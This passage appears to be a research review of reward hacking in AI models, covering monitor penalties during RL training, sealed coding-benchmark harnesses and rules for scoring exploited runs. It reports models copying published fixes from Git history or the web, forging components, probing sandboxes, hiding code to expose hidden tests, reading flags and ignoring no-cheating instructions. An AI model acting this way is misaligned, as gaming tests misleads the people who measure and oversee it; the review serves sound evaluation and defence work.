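*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a similar loophole with Qwen3-4B and ran every setting with ten random seeds. Its main measure is the share of runs that hack, because an average hack rate can hide differences between runs. An average of 60% could mean that every run cheats on most tasks, or that six runs always cheat and four never do. The study measured performance with the loophole disabled, as Wu and Tang did.

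A run counts as hacking if exploits outnumber correct responses, or if correct responses fall below half of their starting rate. The second condition catches runs in which the safeguard itself ruined the training. When one monitor's penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended with a model that produced only wrong answers. A plain hack rate would count those runs as successes for the monitor.

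Models learned to hack in all ten unmonitored runs on the standard problem set. Wong and colleagues then applied penalties based on two kinds of monitor: a language model acting as judge, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Models still hacked in most runs. Those trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

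A calculation by Wong and colleagues helps to explain when a penalty works. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests earns 3, and a flag from the monitor costs 3. Suppose that the monitor is wrong 10% of the time at random and that the model solves 35% of problems honestly. The average rewards are then

hacking: 0.5 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3 × 0.10 = 1.25

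Honest work receives more reward here. With these reward values, that is true only if the monitor's error rate is less than half the model's solve rate. A model that solves 35% of problems therefore needs a monitor that errs less than 17.5% of the time. A model that solves 20%, the starting rate on the standard problems, needs one that errs less than 10% of the time.

By the same reasoning, easier problems should reduce hacking, and they did. On a set where the model initially solved 49% of the problems, it began hacking in six of ten unmonitored runs, compared with all ten on the standard set. With so few runs, six out of ten is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. The timing is stronger evidence, because hacking began about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems, a difference too large to put down to chance.

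Real monitors' errors are not random, and models in training can learn to produce outputs that a particular monitor misses. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will give. Two of the judges correctly classified about 86% and 85% of a fixed set of examples before training, but the models trained with them solved 12.7% and 19.4% of problems.

In preliminary runs with three seeds per setting, the same team also tried a perfect monitor with access to the true labels. Unprotected models hacked on about 79% of test problems, nearly the same as Wu and Tang's 79.0% for Qwen3-4B. With penalties from this monitor, hacking almost disappeared, and the models solved more problems than models trained without any loophole. A training safeguard of this kind therefore need not, in principle, reduce real performance.

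Wong and colleagues also tested improved monitors on two other tasks. In one, a model answers medical questions and can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The improved judge reduced this flattery by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, with no measured loss of correct answers. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the other task, writing biographies, they removed the improvements one at a time and reported that two of the changes to the probe had slightly increased hacking, even though this counted against their own recommendations. Overall, they concluded that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance".

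### A higher score without the monitor

The biography task also has a row in which the unprotected model scores higher even on the measure meant to exclude the loophole. The model writes a paragraph about a famous person and is scored on detail, correctness and quality. Detail depends on the number of factual claims, up to 15. Correctness is the share of those claims that a checker finds supported by the person's Wikipedia page. The loophole is that detail counts double during training. Wong and colleagues disable it by scoring the finished models with equal weights.

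| Measure | Before training | Trained without the loophole | Unmonitored | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | **0.96** | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | **0.49** | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | **0.55** |
| Total | 0.96 | at most 1.40 | **1.46** | 1.25 |

(The total includes a small deduction for overly simple prose, so it can be lower than the sum of the three parts. For the model trained without the loophole, the table gives the sum as an upper limit.)

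Removing the judge raises the total from 1.25 to 1.46. The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so noise does not explain the gap. The unmonitored model learned to fill its biographies with exact dates, places and awards, many of them invented. It makes at least 14 claims per biography on average, and the checker finds support for one or two. The model trained without the loophole makes five or six, and the checker finds support for two or three. The checker sees only the opening of each Wikipedia page and counts anything it can't find there as unsupported, so these figures overstate the error rates. However, the same checker scores all the models, and correctness fell to less than half its level before training.

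Equal weights did not remove the flaw, because a model can still raise its total by making up for lost correctness with extra detail. Once the loophole in the coding task is disabled, a model can score only by passing the real tests, but in the biography task it can keep inventing facts and still receive points for them. Wong and colleagues write that the biography measure does not specifically penalize the hack, and they report its parts separately. Copying only the total into an ablation table would make dropping the judge look like the better choice. A separate column for correctness prevents that, much as tables in safe reinforcement learning list cost beside return.

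### Labelling unfinished ablations

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same weakness when training an agent to answer questions by searching. The reward was the sum of five parts: a score for how closely the answer matched the correct one, credit for support in the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. The agent could earn most of these points without being right. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Soon afterwards the outputs became too long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again.

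The remedy was a gate that multiplies the other four parts by a factor close to zero when the answer is wrong. With F for the answer's match score between 0 and 1, σ for the same rising function as before and B for the sum of the other parts,

reward = F + F·σ(F)·B.

A wrong answer with F = 0 earns nothing for good behaviour, and a fully correct one earns 73% of B. One weakness of the gate is that if a task is so hard that F is almost always zero, the behavioural parts almost never count, so the agent can't learn from them.

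Verma then removed parts of the design and listed the results with a status and a strength of claim for each:

| Removed or changed | Status | Result | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts except the match score | Done, stopped near step 600 | Collapses, with excessive searching | Strong |
| The gate | Done | Survives, but performs worse | Strong |
| Clip-Cov, a method for keeping outputs varied | Done | Survives, but unstable | Strong |
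| The gate's dependence on correctness | Done | Worst of the changes to the design | Strong |
| Credit for supported answers | Partial, out of memory near step 618 | Appears essential | Moderate |
| Penalty for too many searches | Paused near step 250 | Too early to say | Weak |
| Penalty for repeated searches | Queued | None yet | Pending |

Two of these runs ended after about 600 steps but have different labels. The agent with only the match score had already collapsed when Verma stopped the run, so the result was clear. The run without credit for supported answers ran out of memory and crashed before it produced a clean result. If a table listed both as ordinary rows with a final score, readers could not tell which run had shown that a safeguard was necessary and which had simply crashed.

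The labels could be stricter. "Strong" describes Verma's own confidence, and the table gives neither the number of seeds nor the size of each effect. But the unfinished rows are useful even without a score. The row for repeated searches shows that nobody has yet tested whether that penalty does anything. If Verma had left that row out, readers might have assumed that every part of the reward had been tested and found useful.

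## Safeguards in the test environment: the same models with the answers out of reach

Sealing the test environment changes only what the model can reach during the test, so both rows of the table describe the same model. A penalty or monitor used in training, by contrast, changes the model itself. Most of the evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where several teams have run the same models on the same tasks, first with the answers within reach and then with them out of reach.

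### How a benchmark can contain its own answers

SWE-bench and its successors turn repaired bugs into tasks. In each task, an agent gets a bug report from a public software project and the project's code at the commit (saved version) just before the repair, and must fix the bug. The fix is then graded by hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300. Because the real repair is public, an agent may be able to find it instead of working out its own.

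The nearest copy of the answer is often on the test machine itself. Programmers keep a project's history in a system called Git. Resetting a project to an old commit leaves the later commits on the disk, including the one with the repair, until somebody deletes them. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a package that strips malicious code from web pages. The bug description suggested that an earlier change had caused the fault. The agent searched the history once, by issue number, and found a commit containing the same change as the official repair.

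The public web holds more copies of the answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's 2026 study for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that found a mirror of the benchmark with the hidden tests and the reference solution. Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program, but the test machine had a later version of jq without the bug. The agent failed to reproduce the bug, inferred that it had already been fixed, and searched for the fix.

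### What a sealed harness removes

To keep the answers out of reach, Cursor's sealed harness replaces the project's Git history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries from which the agent can install software the project needs.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) restricts its test environment less tightly. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same single-commit history but a network block that covers only five GitHub addresses, and warns that stronger models may find other workarounds. For instance, an agent that searches the whole disk could find the original history, which CAIS moves to an obscure folder on the same disk.

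*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition with 642 tasks, lets the agent connect only to the model that drives it. It also grades the agent's changes in a fresh copy of the test machine. With the network closed, some agents that could not download a component forged one outside the code they were submitting. The forgeries passed on the agents' own machines but failed on the fresh copies.

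Cutting a test environment off from the web can protect outsiders as well as scores. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, after its Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

### Cursor's comparison

Cursor began by measuring how often agents retrieved the answer. An auditing agent read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything Opus did, but not whether the run had passed. It found that Opus had looked up the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of all runs, and had extracted it from the Git history in 9%. It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

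Cursor then reran the benchmark in the sealed harness. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, and the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The audit and the rerun imply very different solve rates for the same model. If the audited runs passed at the published rate of 87.1%, about 55% of all runs passed with a retrieved fix (0.63 × 87.1), and only 32% passed without one. With the answers out of reach, Opus passed 73%. If none of those passes were exploits, opening the harness lowered the solve rate by 41 points and raised the exploited share by 55, for a net gain of 14 points in the pass rate.

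So Opus looked up many repairs that it could have worked out itself. Dan and colleagues saw the same thing while preparing their edition. A frontier model had copied the official repair from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those, about two-thirds, once GitHub was blocked. As in the training experiments, a team has to close the loophole to measure what a model can do.

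### How the ranking changed

For SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor published open and sealed scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Sorting the sealed scores gives a second ranking. These eight rows show most of the movement:

| Model (effort setting) | Open score | Open rank | Sealed score | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 8 | 74.36% | 14 |
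| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33% | 12 | 75.72% | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11% | 16 | 75.22% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 18 | 74.20% | 15 |

Composer drops from 9th to last. Opus 4.6 (max) climbs from 15th to 8th even though its score fell slightly, because most of the entries above it lost much more. Composer leads Opus by 2.8 points in the open harness but trails it by 4.5 in the sealed one, so someone choosing between them by their open scores would pick the model that solves fewer bugs unaided.

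The top three entries keep their places, so the leak did not decide the winner, but it did inflate the margin. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open harness and by 6.0 in the sealed one, so about three-fifths of the apparent progress between the two versions came from access to the answers. Raising Opus 4.8 from low to max effort also adds more with the answers available (11.7 points) than without them (7.7).

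The exact ranks in the middle deserve less weight. Cursor gives no confidence intervals, and a single run on 300 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points at these scores. In the sealed column, the nine entries from 8th to 16th are within 2.8 points of each other, and Composer is last by only one point. Composer's 7.5-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it also dropped 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

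### How far the figures hold

Cursor sells a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, citing Cursor's own as an example. Both are reasons to check for bias. But Cursor included its own model, Composer, which had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that the company does not consider Composer's open score there reliable. This suggests that Cursor was not only trying to embarrass its rivals.

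The auditor is a weaker point, since it is a model and Jain reports no check against human readers. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study of three open models, compared its panel of three judge models with human annotators. The two agreed on whether the agent had tried to exploit a leak in 87.8% of runs, and on whether it had succeeded in 82.3%. If Cursor's auditor is about as good, the 63% could be off by a fair amount, though the sealed scores do not depend on the auditor.

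The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. Jain mentions that attempts to find the answer increased when the instructions told a model to keep working without stopping. Ludwig and colleagues measured the effect of a prompt on SWE-bench Multilingual, after cleaning the Git history in every condition. They varied network access and, separately, added an instruction to build the solution independently from the code provided:

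| Model | Default prompt, network on | Default prompt, network off | Added instruction, network on | Added instruction, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Under the default prompt, cutting network access lowers scores by 9 to 13 points. With the added instruction, it lowers two models' scores by 0.3 points and raises the third's by 2.1. An ablation of the seal can show a large effect or almost none for the same model on the same tasks, depending on the prompt, so readers can't interpret the result without knowing which prompt was used. Ludwig and colleagues still advise against relying on the instruction alone, because a model can ignore it.

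Two other teams removed only the later Git history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after the cleanup, with one run each, and none of the eight scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Cursor's result went in the same direction.

The other comparison fits less well. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, whereas Cursor closed both the history and the network and saw almost no change in the same model. Prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues tell Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, and an agent that must make that many may look in more places. Whatever the cause, the drop weakens Jain's conclusion that newer models exploit leaks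 far more than older ones, because Opus 4.6 seems to have been able to exploit them in the right harness.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

A sealed score does not show whether the model looked for the answers. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined this on 20 tasks involving the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private collection that shares none with the public benchmarks. Gui blocked the network, deleted all later commits from the history, and let the agents read the code but not edit it. Nine models each attempted every task three times.

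Gui sorts the searches by how far they stray from ordinary engineering. At the lowest level, the agent uses normal Git commands to look for later commits, or tries to fetch the fix from the project's website. At the next level, it searches Git's raw storage for commits that no branch points to. At the highest level, it leaves the project and searches the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or it probes the limits of the sandbox. Routine browsing of the full history and recalling a fix from training do not count.

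Nearly every model searched for the answer. On a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a project at the commit before the repair, and that the repair might still be in storage. It looked for stray commits, tested the network and searched the disk for other copies of the source. GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had a fix for its task and tried to download it. When that failed, it checked that the failure was real, looked for later branches, and then solved the problem by analysing the code.

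The models searched mainly on the harder tasks, as judged by how much a model's reward varied between attempts. Some searched far more often than others. On the last ten tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine, while Kimi K2.7's only recorded search was a query about installed packages, on a build failure where Gui considers such queries ordinary work.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, also did nothing except query packages on that one build task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. This is hard to accept, because Cursor's audit of the same model found retrieval in most runs. The two studies used different harnesses, prompts and tasks, and Gui's agents were restricted to reading, so it is unclear which difference matters. The rate for a later model, Claude Opus 5, was in between. With the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32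 of the 642 runs (5%) that Dan and colleagues recorded, and in 25 of those 32 it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair.

Gui attributes the searches to training in environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, given how quickly models in the training experiments picked up loopholes, but Gui trained no models and so could not test it. The study also records only whether a kind of search occurred in any of three runs, not how often, and it leaves out the GPT and Qwen models. It does establish that models also search for answers outside the well-known benchmarks. A team that removes a seal should expect many current models to look for whatever the seal was hiding.

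### What a seal leaves in place

Sealing the test environment cannot remove what a model already remembers. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the locked edition of SWE-bench Pro, but the repairs were public before the model existed. Dan and colleagues note that their protocol prevents retrieval during the test, but not memorization during training. Gui treats recall as honest, while Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit when the agent writes code from a remembered repair. By their count, 15% to 26% of runs under the default prompt still passed with the help of an exploit after they cut network access.

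A seal also doesn't make weak tests stronger. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 tasks from the same locked edition and found wrong repairs that pass the tests on 23 of them. One was a lookup table of the 16 queries the tests use, and another was a security option that rejects only the two inputs tested. These examples show that the tests can be fooled, but not that agents fooled them in the scored runs. Still, a sealed pass rate is only an upper limit on the solve rate.

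### Looking things up as part of the job

Some engineers would object that the open harness is the realistic one and that the seal handicaps good agents. Professional programmers search the web, read old commits and copy published fixes every day, and an employer would be annoyed by one who spent an afternoon rediscovering a fix that a search would have found. Jain accepts part of this objection, writing that for some evaluations "broad access may be part of the task".

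Sealing the test environment also removes legitimate help. Some bug reports link to further discussion or to images, and an agent without web access cannot open them. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this loss but bans web retrieval anyway, arguing that the risk of leaks outweighs it. Programmers also use old commits to find out why a piece of code looks the way it does. The same paper forbids two standard commands for reading Git history, and Cursor's single-commit history removes the old commits along with the new ones.

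The main reply, from NIST, is that an engineer fixing a real bug cannot look ahead to see how somebody else solved the same problem. This is right for a new bug. It is less convincing for a company that runs an old version of some public software, where a fix may well exist already and the best thing an agent can do is find it. An open harness can measure that skill, provided people report the score as the share of already fixed bugs that the agent can fix by any means, including finding the published fix. Described that way, 87.1% is a legitimate result for Opus 4.8. But it is a poor guide to how the model would do on a bug that nobody has fixed, for which 73.0% is the better estimate.

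The objection also raises the factual question of how much of the 14-point difference came from legitimate help. Ludwig and colleagues' results suggest that little of it did, since models told to work independently gained almost nothing from network access. But that instruction confined them to the code provided, so it may have discouraged reading documentation as well as copying repairs. The 351 copied repairs are better evidence. All 114 passes that disappeared when GitHub was blocked had relied on a copied solution, so the agents had not earned those points in the open score, even if the block also deprived them of legitimate help.

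Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes a narrower seal that leaves the agent all the history from before the repair and blocks GitHub, but doesn't otherwise change network access. After the change, the company found no trace of later commits in the agents' logs, though two Cursor agents tried to fetch more history. Running the same models under this seal and a complete one would show how many points the old commits and the rest of the web add. Any points gained without retrieving repairs would measure how much the complete seal overblocks.

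## Counting exploited runs: as failures, as successes or not at all

A team that tests agents in an open harness can still protect its score after the runs by finding the exploited passes and marking them as failures. This scoring rule is also a safeguard. Removing it requires only an edit to the scoring script, after which the same transcripts produce a higher score.

The team can also delete the exploited runs, which sounds like a fair compromise. Let p be the pass rate and f the share of all runs that are exploited passes. For the earlier example of an agent on 200 tasks, the three rules give these scores:

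| Exploited passes | Score | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | p − f | **59.0%** | 53.0% |
| Dropped | (p − f)/(1 − f) | 59.6% | **62.4%** |
| Count as successes | p | 60.0% | **68.0%** |

The top row is the solve rate and the bottom row is the pass rate. Dropping exploited runs gives a score between the two, because it removes them from the total as well as from the successes. In the example, it also puts the version without the safeguard ahead, by 2.8 points. A team that dropped its exploited runs would therefore still remove the safeguard, even though doing so lowers the solve rate.

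### What each rule assumes

The solve rate measures how often the system completes the task in that harness without cheating, and the pass rate is useful for studying how easy the grader is to fool. Dropping the exploited runs gives the success rate among the remaining runs. Few people need that figure itself, because they usually want to know how the system would do if it could not cheat.

All three scores can serve as estimates of that. Let g be the share of exploited passes that the agent would have solved honestly with the exploit closed. Its solve rate would then be

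p − f + g·f.

Counting exploited passes as failures assumes that g is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that g is 1. Dropping them gives the right answer if g equals (p − f)/(1 − f), that is, if the agent would have done as well on the tasks it cheated on as it did on the rest.

That assumption fails when agents cheat mainly on tasks they cannot solve. If an agent solves 30% of tasks and passes the rest by cheating, dropping the exploited passes leaves only the tasks it solved, so it scores 100%. Dropping them can also make the score too low. If an agent can solve 60% of tasks but takes a shortcut on half of those, dropping the shortcuts gives 43% and counting them as failures gives 30%, while the plain pass rate gives the correct 60%.

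Reruns that block access to the answers give a rough estimate of g. It was about two-thirds for the model that had copied repairs from GitHub in the tests by Dan and colleagues. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's audit and sealed rerun imply about 0.75. Dropping the exploited runs would have given Opus about 71%, close to its sealed score of 73%, whereas counting them as failures gives 32%. So dropping exploited runs can work well when a model looks up answers to easy and hard tasks alike. A solve rate from an open harness that counts these runs as failures can badly understate what a model that cheats often can do.

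### Hacking puzzles with published solutions

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports figures from which readers can calculate all three scores. The study tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a collection of "capture the flag" puzzles in which the agent has to exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to obtain a hidden string, the flag. The puzzles come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and solutions to many of them are online. The agents had web search and up to 30 minutes per task. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs.

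One prompt did not mention cheating. With it, 210 of 506 runs passed, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Here are the three scores for all the models together and for four of them:

| Model | Exploited passes fail | Dropped | Exploited passes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 models | 26.1% (132 of 506) | 30.8% (132 of 428) | 41.5% (210 of 506) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 66.7% (8 of 12) | 82.6% (19 of 23) |
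| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% (15 of 23) | 78.9% (15 of 19) | 82.6% (19 of 23) |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.7% (2 of 23) | 13.3% (2 of 15) | 43.5% (10 of 23) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 17.6% (3 of 17) | 39.1% (9 of 23) |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tie on pass rate, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks without exploits. Dropping the exploited runs leaves Opus 4.8 with a score based on only 12 tasks and GPT-5.5 with one based on a different set of 19.

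Dropping the exploited passes leaves a sample that is easier than the benchmark. On five of the 23 tasks, no model found an honest solution under this prompt, and those five tasks account for 40 of the 78 exploited passes. Without the exploited passes, the five tasks' share of the sample falls from 22% to 16%.

The score also depends on which runs a team drops. In another 89 runs, the agent tried to cheat and still failed. Dropping those runs too raises the score from 31% to 39%. A paper that reports a score "excluding cheating" therefore has to specify whether it excluded only the passes achieved by cheating or every run in which the agent tried to cheat.

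The 26.1% figure may be too low as a measure of honest work, for two reasons. First, the prompt did not prohibit looking up solutions, so some agents may have had no reason to think this was off limits. Second, searching for a published solution counted as cheating even if the search returned nothing. If an agent then worked out the answer alone, its run was still counted as an exploited pass.

### What instructions against cheating changed

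The other two prompts prohibited cheating. The standard one told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The severe one listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
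| Exploited passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | **42.2%** | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | **36.0%** | 34.4% |

The severe instruction is a safeguard, and the first and last columns form an ablation of it. Removing the instruction raises the pass rate by 4.9 points, because the exploited share rises by 13.2 points while the solve rate falls by 8.3. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −1 to +11 points for the rise in the pass rate, which could therefore be due to chance, and about 3 to 14 points for the fall in the solve rate. Anyone choosing a prompt by pass rate would still remove the instruction.

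The models solved 42 more tasks honestly with the severe instruction than without it. Compared with the 78 exploited passes, that suggests g is roughly one half. Kouremetis and colleagues think the instructions redirected effort into real problem-solving, which fits the results from blocking GitHub. Part of the increase may also come from agents that would have solved the task anyway and now did so without a pointless search.

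The standard column leaves out Grok 4.20. Under the standard prompt, the model ended most of its runs almost immediately, 13 without using any tools, and Kouremetis and colleagues excluded all 23 runs as invalid. That is reasonable if the cause was technical. But if the prompt caused the model to give up, they should count as failures, and the solve rate would be 34.4%, the same as with the severe prompt.

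It is doubtful that the instructions ever backfired. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a blog summary of the same study, reported that four models cheated more when told not to. The full paper attributes the increases to chance, which in effect retracts that claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one exploited pass to two under the standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next from none to two under the severe one. Two runs of the same model with the same prompt can differ by about four tasks out of 23. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which attempted to cheat on 7 tasks without an instruction and on 16 with the standard one. But its sessions were abnormally long, the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the model did not cheat at all under the severe prompt.

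The evidence for a change in method is stronger. Cases of cheating by web search fell from 161 to 25 under the severe prompt, while cases of searching the test machine for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the machine before began to do so. In one run, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution, wrote that it should not read it, failed for another 80 messages and then opened it. This supports Ludwig and colleagues' advice not to rely on instructions alone.

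### How METR measures a time horizon

On a benchmark with a simple average, scores under the three rules can differ by at most f. The difference can be far larger when a team fits a curve to the results and extrapolates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this to calculate a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time.

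METR gives the model a set of software tasks, usually with six runs each, and records which runs succeed. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 2 hours and β at 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Fitting finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones.

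The curve's two parameters depend on each other, so results at one end of the scale affect the curve at the other. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line sooner.

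### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under all three rules:

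| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what the model could do.

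The model's rank also depends on the rule. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Sol ranks below both if cheating counts as failure and far above both if it counts as success.

A simplified version of the curve shows how a few long tasks can produce such a spread. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, which makes its time horizon 16 hours. Then suppose that counting exploits as successes raises its score on the 16-hour tasks to 75%. The odds of success are now 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at 16 hours. The curve divides the odds by the same factor, here 3, each time the task gets 16 times longer, so they reach 1 to 1 at 16 × 16 = 256 hours. An extra 25 points on the longest tasks therefore multiplies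 the time horizon by 16, to a length far beyond that of any task in the test.

METR's real test set had the same shortage of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer and none exceeded 30 hours. For this reason, METR already treated any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Discarding exploited runs makes the shortage worse, because a task drops out entirely if the model cheats in every run of it. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. The curve then has to be extrapolated from shorter tasks, which explains why the interval for this rule is so wide.

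Counting Sol's exploited runs as successes rather than failures changes its estimate by a factor of at least 24. Other sources of error are much smaller. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve changed Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the results by a factor of 2.3.

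Of the three, 11.3 hours is the most defensible to quote, because METR applies the same rule to other models and the figure lies within the range of its tasks. However, it is not a safe lower limit, because METR may have missed some of the cheating, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores. OpenAI, Sol's developer, supplied those scores, which makes them weaker evidence than METR's own tests. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions.

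METR has since extended its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the need to extrapolate, but METR still has to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats.

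How exploited runs are counted may hardly matter for some newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring or broke limits in 0.8% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Gray Swan designed its scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the rates on an ordinary benchmark would probably differ.

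### When the detector is wrong

All of these calculations require somebody to identify the exploited runs. A detector can miss an exploit, which raises the reported solve rate, or flag an honest run, which lowers it. Suppose it catches a share s of the exploited passes and wrongly flags a share r of the honest ones. If every flagged pass counts as a failure, then

reported solve rate = (1 − r)(p − f) + (1 − s)f.

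The first term is the honest passes that the detector leaves alone, and the second is the exploits it misses.

METR (2025) built a dataset of agent runs with labelled examples of reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour to test monitors, and found that the best ones caught about 80% to 90% of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. With s at 85% and r at 5%, the solve rates in the 200-task example would be 56.2% with the safeguard and 52.6% without it, instead of 59% and 53%, so the true gap of 6 points would shrink to 3.6. It shrinks because false alarms remove more honest passes from the version with the safeguard, which has more of them, and missed exploits add more false passes to the version without it, which cheats more often. If the detector caught fewer than about 59% of exploits, the version without the safeguard would appear to solve more tasks.

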